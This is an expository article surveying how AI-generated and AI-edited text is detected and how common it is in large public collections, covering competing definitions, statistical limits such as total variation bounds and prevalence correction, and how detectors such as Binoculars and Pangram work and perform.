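# Detecting AI-influenced text in large public collections of writing

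## What counts as AI-influenced text, and what a detector is asked to decide

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and produces new text piece by piece. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first such program to reach a mass audience, on 30 November 2022. Since then people have used language models to write and revise web pages, essays, news articles and scientific papers, mostly without saying so. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of the web pages a public crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. Detection means trying to recognise such text from its wording, and a detector is a program that scores a single text for signs of AI writing.

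A trait is a property that text takes from the model behind it, such as a tone or an opinion. Traits in AI-influenced text are worth tracing partly because they reach readers. Visokay and colleagues point out that an institution that publishes such text implicitly endorses the model's conventions as its own. Traits also reach later models, because the crawlable web is a main source of training text. In experiments on "subliminal learning", one model has acquired another's disposition from text that showed no sign of it.

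### From human writing to AI writing

AI-influenced text is any text that a language model wrote or changed, in whole or in part. The extreme case is AI-generated text, whose wording comes entirely from a model. The category also includes AI-edited text, which a person wrote and a model then changed, and human-edited AI drafts, which a model wrote and a person then reworked.

People often use these systems to edit text. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked for changes to the user's own text. That count includes requests for criticism, so not all of these messages led to AI-edited text.

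Many real cases don't fit these terms well. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a writer who asks a model only to correct the grammar, another who accepts a model's outline and then writes every sentence, and another who receives a full draft and rebuilds each paragraph while correcting the reasoning. The terms above depend on who produced the wording, so the writer who used the outline has produced human text, even though a model supplied the structure of the argument. One could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. Schnell's own paper is also hard to classify. GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures for it and generated portions of early drafts, Schnell rewrote most sections, and another model then helped with the language of some rewritten ones.

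The organisers of PAN, a series of competitions in authorship analysis, tried finer classes. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, report on a contest with six of them:

- fully human text
- human text that a model polished
- machine text that a model reworked to disguise its origin
- text that a person began and a model continued
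- deeply mixed text
- machine text that a person edited

The best entry in the six-class contest reached an F1 score of 0.65. (F1 combines the share of AI texts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) In the same year's contest on separating purely AI-generated text from human text, the best entry had a mean score of 0.99. The gap only roughly indicates how much harder the finer task is, because the two contests used different texts and measures, and six classes leave more room for error than two.

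Part of the difficulty is that a person's and a model's contributions can combine in different ways. If a person writes one paragraph and asks a model for the next, the result is what Thai and colleagues call heterogeneous mixed text. Every word has one author, so one can look for the boundary between them and ask what percentage of the text came from the model. If the person instead asks the model to paraphrase the paragraph, the result is homogeneous mixed text, in which each sentence expresses the person's idea in the model's words. Because no word or sentence can be correctly assigned to only one of them, it makes more sense to ask how heavily the model changed the text.

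### One text, several definitions

Researchers have not agreed on what they are trying to detect. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, collect competing definitions. One survey counts any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a letter corrected by an automatic grammar checker. Another counts only language model output that is cohesive, grammatical and pertinent, which excludes incoherent output.

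The disagreement arises because authorship is a fact about how someone made a text, and the detector has only the finished text. Schnell formalizes this by letting Z be the complete history of a document and X its finished words. Whoever builds a test collection applies some rule g that turns each history into a label, Y = g(Z), and the detector must guess Y from X. X may not preserve enough of Z for this, since people sometimes write the way models do and can revise a model's prose until it looks ordinary. The rule g may also be wrong for the person who later uses the detector, in which case a high accuracy score has little bearing on that person's decision.

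Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, tested how scores for likeness to machine writing vary when the origin of the texts stays the same. Four families of models wrote Russian texts for 45 tasks, each worded in several ways, and four procedures scored the texts. Changing the wording of the tasks lowered three of the scores and raised the fourth. All the texts in that comparison were machine-made, so the procedures cannot all have been measuring authorship. Kirichenko concludes that two scores may differ without either being wrong, because nobody has shown that they measure the same thing.

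*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of competing definitions. For its collection, AITDNA, 99 people wrote in an editor that logged every keystroke edit, every prompt and every model suggestion. Each participant was asked to write one text alone and three with a model, which could continue or revise a passage. Removing texts with long pasted passages left 362, 95 of them written without AI. The texts average 459 words and about 23 switches between human and AI wording, or roughly one every 20 words, so dividing a text into one human block and one AI block evidently misrepresents how people write with these tools.

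Dycke and colleagues had the full history of each text, so they could label the same writing under different definitions and see how a detector's results changed. They distinguish seven definitions, and the table gives results for Pangram, a commercial detector, under the ones they tested it on. The false positive rate is how often the detector flags passages that count as human under the definition.

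| Definition | What counts as AI | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | A whole text, if at least half its tokens (words or pieces of words) came from a model | 0.93 | 15.5% |
| Sentence | A sentence, by the same rule | 0.85 | 33.5% |
| Boundary | AI passages, given a fixed number of switches between authors | not tested | not tested |
| Intent | AI sentences that came from a request for more than language polishing | 0.25 | 60.1% |
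| Content | AI sentences that answer the assignment directly or contain a key idea | 0.44 | 56.1% |
| Membership | Word sequences absent from a reference collection of human writing | 0.74 | 41.9% |
| Author identification | Word sequences absent from the same author's other writing | not tested | not tested |

The fall from 0.93 to 0.25 makes Pangram look worse than it is. Under the intent definition, the label depends on the prompt, which the detector never sees, and a sentence that a model only polished counts as human. Pangram presumably flags many such sentences as AI, and each one counts as an error. The researchers also treated every verdict other than "human" as "AI", including "mixed". Still, many universities and conferences have rules that draw the same distinction, allowing polishing but forbidding generation. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently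 Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes that such rules cannot currently be enforced for reviewers.

Even a document-level definition requires choosing a minimum share of AI tokens. Dycke and colleagues varied this threshold between 10% and 50%, a range they consider plausible for real policies, and scored one simple detector on several collections. Its F1 score changed by 0.07 on AITDNA and by as much as 0.8 on a collection with few mostly-AI texts. In two older collections, every mixed document is labelled "AI", including some in which the researchers' reconstruction found no AI tokens. It is therefore hard to interpret a published accuracy figure without knowing the labelling rule.

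### One document or a whole collection

Teachers, editors and prize juries ask whether a particular document was written with AI. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the matter was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described it. Kirichenko notes that missing a machine-written text does little harm, while a false accusation does great harm to the person accused, and that proving one's own authorship is harder than disputing someone else's.

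Prevalence is the true proportion of AI-influenced texts in a collection, and estimating it does not require deciding whether any single author used AI. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) acknowledges that detectors sometimes misclassify individual documents but finds that differences in punctuation, words and phrases become visible across very large collections. A larger sample reduces chance errors, but it does not lower the rate at which a detector wrongly flags human texts.

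Most detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. Sensitivity is then the share of AI-influenced texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a good AUC can still produce unusable flags at a particular threshold. On AITDNA, a method called Log Rank, which uses each word's rank in a model's list of likely next words, had an AUC of 0.825 under the document definition, but at the threshold used in the comparison of definitions it flagged 98.6% of the texts that counted as human.

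The score may not be a probability either. Schnell lists several things that "98% AI-generated" might mean, including a rank within some reference collection, an estimated fraction of AI-like sentences, and a model's raw output rescaled to look like a percentage. Even a true probability would depend on how common AI text was in the data the developer used to calibrate the detector.

The share of flagged texts that are human-written depends heavily on how common AI-generated text is in the collection. If 5% of 10,000 texts are AI-generated, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 450 of the 500 AI texts and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so about 17% of the flagged texts are human. With the same detector, that share would be 52% if only 1% of the texts were AI-generated, and about 1% if half were. People judging a single flagged essay seldom know how common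 AI-generated text is among the essays it came from.

For the collection question the same 545 flags are much better evidence. Write *p* for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity, *a* for the false positive rate and *f* for the share of texts flagged. Flags come from both groups, so

$$f = p\,s + (1-p)\,a, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad p = \frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

With *f* at 5.45%, the formula gives (0.0545 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.05, which matches the true 5%. The formula can't be used to tell which 95 flags were wrong.

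This calculation depends on knowing *a*. If *a* is really 4.5% but the analyst believes it is 1%, the detector flags about 878 texts, nearly half of them human-written, and the formula gives a prevalence of 8.7%.

### Writing from before ChatGPT

Measuring a false positive rate requires texts that are certainly human, preferably of the same kind as the texts under study. The usual source is writing from before ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues took 30 snapshots of the web from 2019 to 2021 and counted every flagged page as an error. They had set the threshold of their main detector, an open version of Pangram, to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in these snapshots and 28.5% of the pages combining English with another language. The errors clustered by website, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector.

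A few of those pages may have contained output from earlier models such as GPT-2. Counting that output as human would inflate the false positive rate, which would lower the final estimate of prevalence. That error is fairly harmless in a study reporting a rise. The researchers also ran a newer commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

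Other studies that ran detectors on old writing found very different error rates. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports rates from under 1% to nearly 100% for different detectors on the same academic texts by non-native writers from 2018 to 2022. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), two commercial detectors rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI", but the error rate for one of them, GPTZero, rose tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts also counted. Pew Research Center, using the open version of Pangram, flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021 and 2022, well below the 4.5% that Visokay and colleagues found. The two teams sampled the web differently and may have set different cut-offs, so an error rate from one study can't simply be reused in another, even for the same detector.

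A web snapshot shows only that a page was written by the snapshot's date. A page in a 2021 snapshot must be at least that old, but a page in a 2026 snapshot may date from 2009, and Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages. The share of AI text on the web at a given moment is therefore a different measure from the share among newly written pages.

The control may also become outdated, because it measures errors on human writing from 2021 and people may since have picked up habits from the models they use, a possibility Geng and Poibeau take seriously. If so, detectors could flag more human writing now than they did then. Visokay and colleagues let the error rates in their model shift once after the control period, but they partly assume the size of that shift because the later pages have no reliable labels. They acknowledge that only this assumption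 lets them distinguish a shift in sensitivity from a real change in prevalence.

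## What statistical theory says can and cannot be detected

Some of a detector's errors occur because its developers missed useful patterns in the wording, and better training can remove those. Even the best possible detector would still make some errors, because people and models sometimes produce the same text. In statistical theory, the limit on how well any detector can classify a single text depends only on how much human and AI writing overlap. Measuring AI use across a whole collection is much easier, provided the analyst knows the detector's error rates.

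### The limit for one text

Total variation distance, or TV, is a standard measure of how much two sources of text differ. For any set of possible texts, such as all those containing the word "delve", a human text and an AI text each have some chance of falling in the set. TV is the largest difference between these two chances across all possible sets. It is 0 if the two sources are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

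The texts that a detector flags are themselves such a set. An AI text falls in it with a probability equal to the sensitivity *s*, and a human text with a probability equal to the false positive rate *a*, so *s* − *a* cannot exceed TV. At any given false positive rate, then, the sensitivity is at most *a* + TV, and of course never more than 1. AUC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, so the area under this ceiling is the highest possible AUC:

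$$\text{AUC} \;\le\; \int_0^1 \min(a+\text{TV},\,1)\,da \;=\; \frac{1}{2}+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves this bound for every detector that uses only the text. With a TV of 0.2, AUC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With a TV of 0.9, it is at most 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995. The last column of the table uses a related result that Schnell derives. When half the texts are AI-generated, even the best detector misclassifies a share of (1 − TV)/2.

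| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate | Smallest possible share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

The best possible detector scores each text by how much more likely the AI source was to produce it than the human source was. Even this detector's AUC is often below the upper bound, but it is always at least (1 + TV)/2. With a TV of 0.2, the AUC is between 0.60 and 0.68.

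Nobody can calculate the TV between human and AI writing directly, because there are far too many possible texts, but a detector's accuracy gives a lower bound. Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that if a classifier is right on a share *A* of a balanced test set, TV is at least 2*A* − 1. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence that TV is small, because the classifier may just be bad.

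In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to become harder because they assumed that more advanced models would imitate human text more closely, which would shrink TV. They had some evidence from GPT-2, whose larger versions came closer to human text on a simplified measure. Detection of unedited AI text has since become very accurate. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested general-purpose models as detectors on documents from 24 public benchmarks. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and flagged one of 9,687 English human texts. That puts TV at about 0.97 or more for this mix of documents, which average 751 words. The theorem still holds, but for such texts the ceiling is close to 1. One likely reason is that companies train chat models to be helpful rather than to reproduce the full range of human writing.

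A high TV between one pair of sources on a benchmark is weak evidence that untested pairs can be separated as well. Schnell stresses that human writing has no single distribution, and neither does AI writing, since a model's output changes with its version and its prompt.

### Several texts from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector can examine several texts from one source, such as the posts on a social media account. If the texts are independent and TV is above zero, detection approaches certainty as more are examined.

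Their proof rests on counting. Suppose TV is 0.2 because there is some set of texts into which 30% of human texts and 50% of AI texts fall. One post is weak evidence. Among 200 posts, though, about 60 would fall in the set if a person wrote them and about 100 if a model did, so one can draw the line at 80. For *n* texts, the chance of a mistake about either kind of account is at most

$$e^{-n\,\text{TV}^2/2},$$

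which is about 2% here. The number of texts that guarantees a given accuracy grows with 1/TV², so with a TV of 0.1 the same guarantee takes 800 posts.

The researchers also tested this on real text by giving a simple word-count classifier two texts from the same source instead of one. Its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed a normal distribution, adding a second, independent score would raise the AUC to only about 0.81. They retrained the classifier on pairs, which may account for some of the difference.

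To count as independent, the texts must all come from the same source, which rules out an account whose owner writes some posts and generates others. Once the source is fixed, knowing one text must also not help predict the next, so posts that repeat a slogan or answer the same prompt aren't independent.

### Why a longer text helps less

Chakraborty and colleagues also apply their theorem to long texts by treating each sentence as a sample. Sentences in one document share a topic, a genre and an author, so they are far from independent. A second version of the theorem accounts for this with a number ρ, which measures how strongly each sentence depends on the ones before it. For a document that keeps to one topic, the proof works only if ρ is less than about half of TV. If TV is 0.2 and ρ is above 0.1, the theorem does not guarantee that adding sentences will ever be enough for reliable detection.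 More generally, Schnell points out that extra text cannot make the best possible detector worse, but the detector's error does not necessarily approach zero as text is added.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculated how much text is needed by detectors that average a score over tokens. The length needed grows with the inverse square of the average difference between human and AI scores per token, and dependence between tokens increases it further. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring tokens, a detector needed 298 tokens to reach 80% sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 161 if the tokens had been independent.

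Real detectors did worse. Janga and Zhan tested three on text from two fairly small open models, with thresholds set separately for each length to flag 5% of human texts. The best was Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. It caught 11% of AI passages at 10 tokens, 29% at 100 and 59% at 200, the longest length tested. A simpler detector based on the probability of the words would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI passages, according to their formula. These methods are old and the figures don't describe the best current detectors, but they show how slowly evidence can accumulate as a text gets longer.

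Dependence between neighbouring words mostly means that more text is needed. A shared author can be a harder problem, because independent samples of human writing in general would each come from a different person, whereas a long essay or a whole account comes from one. If that person writes much as a model does, more text may only confirm the resemblance.

Garland applies this point to student essays. The examiner usually doesn't know how a particular student writes, so the detector has to work for every student. Suppose a share *w* of students write so much like the model that the TV between each student's writing and the model's is at most *d*. A detector with sensitivity *s* must then have an average false positive rate of at least *w*(*s* − *d*). In Garland's example, 10% of students are within a TV of 0.05 of the model, so a detector that catches 80% of AI essays wrongly flags at least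 7.5% of human ones.

The inequality is sound, but the 10% is an illustration. Garland thinks 5% to 20% is plausible at diverse universities, partly because detectors in 2023 wrongly flagged most of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. But those errors do not prove that the essays were close to AI writing, by Garland's reasoning about poor classifiers. The results of Desai and colleagues suggest otherwise. A detector could hardly flag only one human text in 9,687 while catching 97% of AI texts if many of those human texts came from writers that close to a model. Their benchmarks may still underrepresent such writers.

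### Measuring a collection without sorting it

Counting also works when the texts come from many authors and nobody can tell which ones used AI. Suppose a word occurs in 10% of human texts and 15% of AI texts, and 20% of the texts in a collection are AI-generated. Finding the word in a text raises the chance that the text is AI-generated from 20% to only 27%, and not finding it lowers the chance to 19%, so the word can't reliably show which texts are AI-generated.

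The word's overall frequency is far more informative. A collection with no AI text would contain the word in 10% of its texts, and one with a 20% AI share would contain it in

$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 15\% = 11\%.$$

In a sample of 100,000 independent texts, the standard error of a frequency near 10% is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100,000), or about 0.095 percentage points. A rise of one percentage point is therefore more than ten standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. In a sample of 100 texts, the same rise would be a third of a standard error. A larger sample helps because random variation between texts averages out, while the small shift from AI writing is always in the same direction.

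The texts need to be roughly independent here as well. If the 100,000 texts were 10,000 groups of ten near-copies, as can happen with pages built from one template, the standard error would be about three times as large, which would still leave a clear signal.

A wrong baseline is more serious because a larger sample does not correct it. If people had begun using the word in 10.5% of their texts for reasons unrelated to AI, an observed frequency of 11% would imply an AI share of 11%, about half the original estimate. If human use had risen to 11%, there might be no AI text. Researchers rely less on any one word by combining many words in mixture models, which treat a collection as a blend of human and AI writing.

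### Correcting for a detector's errors

The formula given earlier for prevalence, *p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*), works for the word as well as for a detector's flags. If *f*, *a* and *s* are the word's frequencies in the collection, in human texts and in AI texts, the formula gives (0.11 − 0.10) / (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.2, the correct AI share. A weak detector can therefore give a good estimate, but dividing by a small *s* − *a* magnifies chance errors. Here the standard error of the prevalence estimate is about two percentage points, some twenty times that of the frequency.

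Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to correct disease rates for imperfect tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes its limits. If *s* equals *a*, the flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero. If the flagged share is below *a* or above *s*, the estimated prevalence is negative or above 100%, which can mean that the error rates came from unsuitable data.

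Error rates estimated from small samples add uncertainty to the corrected estimate. In an example from the same article, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV, and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the false positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

The correction also requires values of *s* and *a* that are right for the texts being measured. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), it works when human texts and AI texts each have the same distribution as in the test data and only their proportions change. Old writing can supply a false positive rate, but there is no comparable source for the sensitivity because nobody has a labelled sample of the AI-influenced texts that people actually published.

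Visokay and colleagues' main detector caught 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts, or 89.9% when they included a test set closely related to its training data. They left that test set out because using the higher figure would have made their estimates of prevalence about 20% too low. The detector caught only 36.3% of fully AI-generated non-English texts, so using the English figure for those texts would have caused a much larger error.

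Other researchers have simply assumed a sensitivity. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, studied papers on a preprint server with a method that estimates the AI share of a group of papers from their adjectives. The method estimated an AI share of 13.1% for computer science review papers from 2020 to 2022, which they treated as a false positive rate. They also assumed that the method missed no AI text, a sensitivity of 100%, which gave a corrected share of 28.2% for 2025. If the sensitivity were 80%, the same data would give about 37%.

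### What editing changes

When a person edits an AI draft, the text usually becomes more like ordinary human writing, which lowers both TV and the detector's sensitivity. Suppose TV is 0.9 for unedited drafts, and people rewrite half of all drafts so thoroughly that they are indistinguishable from human text. TV for AI-influenced texts as a group then falls to 0.45, and the highest possible AUC falls from 0.995 to about 0.85. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% on unedited drafts and a false positive rate of 1% flags 90% of the unedited half and 1% of the rewritten half, or 45.5% overall.

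The estimate for the whole collection also becomes less accurate. If 20% of the texts are AI-influenced, the detector flags 9.9% of the collection, and an analyst who still assumes a sensitivity of 90% will calculate a prevalence of 10%. A larger sample will make this estimate more precise but will not correct the error.

AI-edited text raises the same difficulty, because it starts out as human writing. Some of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used label a text as AI prose if a model edited it at all, and the lightest edits in one of them changed a median of 2% of the words. On a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly labelled the prose of 96.5% of fully AI-generated texts but only 81.2% of the texts in which a model had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas.

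A real collection contains AI drafts edited to every degree, so a detector's sensitivity on it is an average over a mixture that nobody has observed. The flagged share determines only the product *p*(*s* − *a*). A prevalence of 20% with a sensitivity of 45.5% produces as many flags as a prevalence of 10% with a sensitivity of 90%. If people edit their drafts more heavily from one year to the next, the flagged share can fall even as AI use rises.

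## How detectors for single texts work and how they score in controlled tests

Most detectors for single texts are either likelihood methods or trained classifiers. Likelihood methods use an existing language model to measure how predictable a text is, and assume that AI text uses predictable words more often than human writing does. Trained classifiers learn to tell the two apart from large numbers of labelled examples. The best classifiers now flag almost no human writing in familiar genres, but they can still miss most AI text from a new model or from a genre outside their training data.

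### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so it can score any text. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a three-token phrase with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, it is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.46. If the last probability were 0.001, the log-perplexity would be 3.0. Low values mean predictable text, which is more typical of machines.

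Predictability also depends on the subject, which can mislead detectors. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer was predictable given the request, but a detector is given only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an unlikely pair. A cut-off on log-perplexity would therefore label it human.

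One solution is to compare the text with slightly altered versions of itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, do this in three steps:

1. A small model called T5 replaces random two-word spans until it has altered 15% of the words. The program makes about 100 such versions.
2. The model suspected of having written the text scores the original and each altered version.
3. The program subtracts the average log-probability of the altered versions from that of the original, and adjusts for how much the versions vary.

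DetectGPT compares the probability a model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to reworded versions. A large drop after rewording suggests that a machine wrote the text. A model's own text tends to sit near a local peak of its probability function, so almost any rewording makes it less likely, while rewording a person's sentence can make it more or less likely. On news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method. But it needs probabilities from the suspected model, which ChatGPT did not provide, and it has to score about 100 versions of every text.

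Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed most of that cost. They leave the text as it is and look, at each position, at the other tokens a model might have chosen there. A single pass through the model yields all of these probabilities. The score is

$$d = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where log *p*(*x*) is the log-probability of the actual text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when the model picks the token at every position. Machine text typically scored about 3 and human text about 0. A set of runs that took DetectGPT 22 hours took four minutes. With small open models standing in for the real source, the AUC on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 rose from 0.72 to 0.93.

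Binoculars is built on a similar comparison but uses a ratio:

$$B = \frac{\text{log-perplexity of the text}}{\text{log cross-perplexity}}.$$

The denominator comes from two closely related models. At each position, one model gives its probabilities for the next token, and the program calculates how unlikely a token drawn from those probabilities would be, on average, under the other model. This estimates how unlikely a machine's text should be in that context. Human texts have an average Binoculars score of about 1, and anything below 0.901 counts as machine-generated. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, which is high even for human writing, but its score was 0.73, which implies a denominator of about 3.0. Binoculars therefore classified the passage correctly, although DetectGPT got it wrong.

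Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. They stress that the score measures how likely a language model is to produce a text, which doesn't quite establish who wrote it. The US Constitution gets a machine-like score of 0.76 because models have largely memorised it. Binoculars flagged three of the 11 famous texts they tried. Random strings of tokens score about 1.35, well inside the human range, because no competent model would produce them.

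### Learning from matched pairs

If a classifier is trained on human essays and AI essays that differ in length or topic, it could learn to separate them by those differences alone. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram avoids this by generating a "synthetic mirror" for each human text, an AI text that matches it in topic and length. For a review, the prompt includes the name of the business, the star rating and the number of words. For a student essay, a model suggests a title for the human essay and then writes a new essay under that title. Pangram also removes stock openings such as "Sure, here is an essay", which would make the task too easy.

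The classifier's developers had about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, but adding random examples stopped helping at around 40,000 per genre. Most examples were so easy that the classifier learned nothing more from them, and its accuracy stayed below 98%. To find harder examples, the developers ran the partly trained classifier over the pool of human texts and collected those it wrongly flagged as AI-written. For each one, they generated a mirror, which is an AI text on the same subject, then added both texts to the training set and trained the classifier again. They repeated this until it stopped improving. Because the human text in each new pair resembles AI writing, the classifier has to learn subtler differences.

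On human texts kept out of this process, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% overall, and from 5.34% to 0.05% for Wikipedia articles. The company ran this evaluation itself, but it's easy to see why the method would work, since the first version of Pangram was evidently far from the theoretical limit on detectors described in the previous section.

GPTZero, Pangram's best-known competitor, started in early 2023 by measuring perplexity and "burstiness", the variation of perplexity within a text. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) found that it correctly labelled 98.1% of human abstracts but only 24.3% of those by ChatGPT. GPTZero's developers later tuned it on ChatGPT's output. It now labels a text "AI", "mixed" or "human" and gives a confidence level.

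Companies rarely publish enough about their detectors for outsiders to inspect them. MELD, an open detector, is easier to examine. Noichl (2026) explains in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* that MELD turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects the surrounding words, then measures how close that list is to two sets of reference points, one for human writing and one for families of AI models. Training adjusts both the lists and the reference points. Users then set a threshold using texts they know to be human. Noichl used papers from 2021 and 2022 and accepted a false positive rate of 1%, which is reasonable for a survey but too high for accusing an author.

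General-purpose chat models need no special training to detect AI text, but until recently they were poor at it. In a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy at recognising who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 48.5% for the older Qwen2-72B, which missed nearly all AI texts, to 99.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Chat models can also explain their verdicts, though the explanations aren't always sound. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date before 2022 in a text as proof that a person wrote it. When it did this for texts in which a model had put human ideas into words, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

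### Watermarks

A developer can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a statistical signal called a watermark. In the scheme that Emi and Spero describe, the model uses certain "green" tokens more often than chance would predict, and a program that has the list of green tokens counts them. If half of all tokens are green, a 200-token text by someone who doesn't know the list should contain about 100 green tokens, and fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would contain 130 or more by chance. However, many open models have no watermark, and a second model can remove one by paraphrasing the text. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), OpenAI has not released a watermarking tool, and the company says it is wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers.

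### Accuracy under a cap on false positives

Companies advertise very high accuracy for their detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists 99.98% on AI-generated text for Pangram 3.0 and 99.39% for GPTZero. But *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an earlier version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles and found that they disagreed on 118. In 108 of those cases, Pangram labeled the article AI and GPTZero labeled it human. Nobody knows which was right. If each had been right about 99% of the articles, they could have disagreed on at most 20, so at least one was less accurate on these articles than on its maker's benchmarks.

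RAID, a benchmark that Dugan and colleagues published in 2024, was an early large test of detectors on varied text, with six million texts from eleven models in eight genres. As Kirichenko recounts, detectors failed when the models used a different sampling rule to choose words or when someone altered the text to evade detection. RAID's models are now old, but detectors' performance still depends on such conditions. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) ran Binoculars on several public collections at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It caught 77% of the AI texts in part of RAID, 54% of AI-written peer reviews, and 24% of the AI texts in a newer benchmark called MIRAGE.

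AUC averages performance over all thresholds, so it can hide such failures. It includes false positive rates of 20% or 50%, which are too high for anyone to responsibly accuse a student. A more useful test fixes the highest acceptable false positive rate and then compares sensitivity. Jabarian and Imas did this in 2025 with four detectors and 1,992 passages from six everyday genres. Kirichenko reports that in this audit, open detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for machine text, and only one commercial system could still detect AI writing when false positives were capped at 0.5%. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) cites the audit to support the claim that Pangram is the strongest commercial detector.

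*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) finds the same ranking with seven detectors. Pangram's overall score was 0.982, followed by GPTZero at 0.909 and Originality.ai at 0.897. Originality.ai caught more AI text than some competitors but also flagged more human text, so its higher detection rate came partly from a general tendency to label text as AI.

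The newest version of Pangram, 4.1, did better still in Desai and colleagues' test. It caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Gemini 4 Carbon, and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones. A sample of that size with no errors suggests that the true false positive rate for such texts is probably below about 0.03%. The researchers had removed non-English texts and other documents whose human origin they doubted. One of them works for the company that makes Pangram. They also tested the detectors on 200 stories newer than the detectors' training data. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction, so memorised benchmarks can't explain much of the detectors' success.

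### When the writing model changes

Developers train a detector on text from the models that exist at the time. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how the arrival of a new model affects detection. They had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published between 2009 and 2018. The rewrites are AI-edited text, since the content came from people. They then trained their own detectors and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

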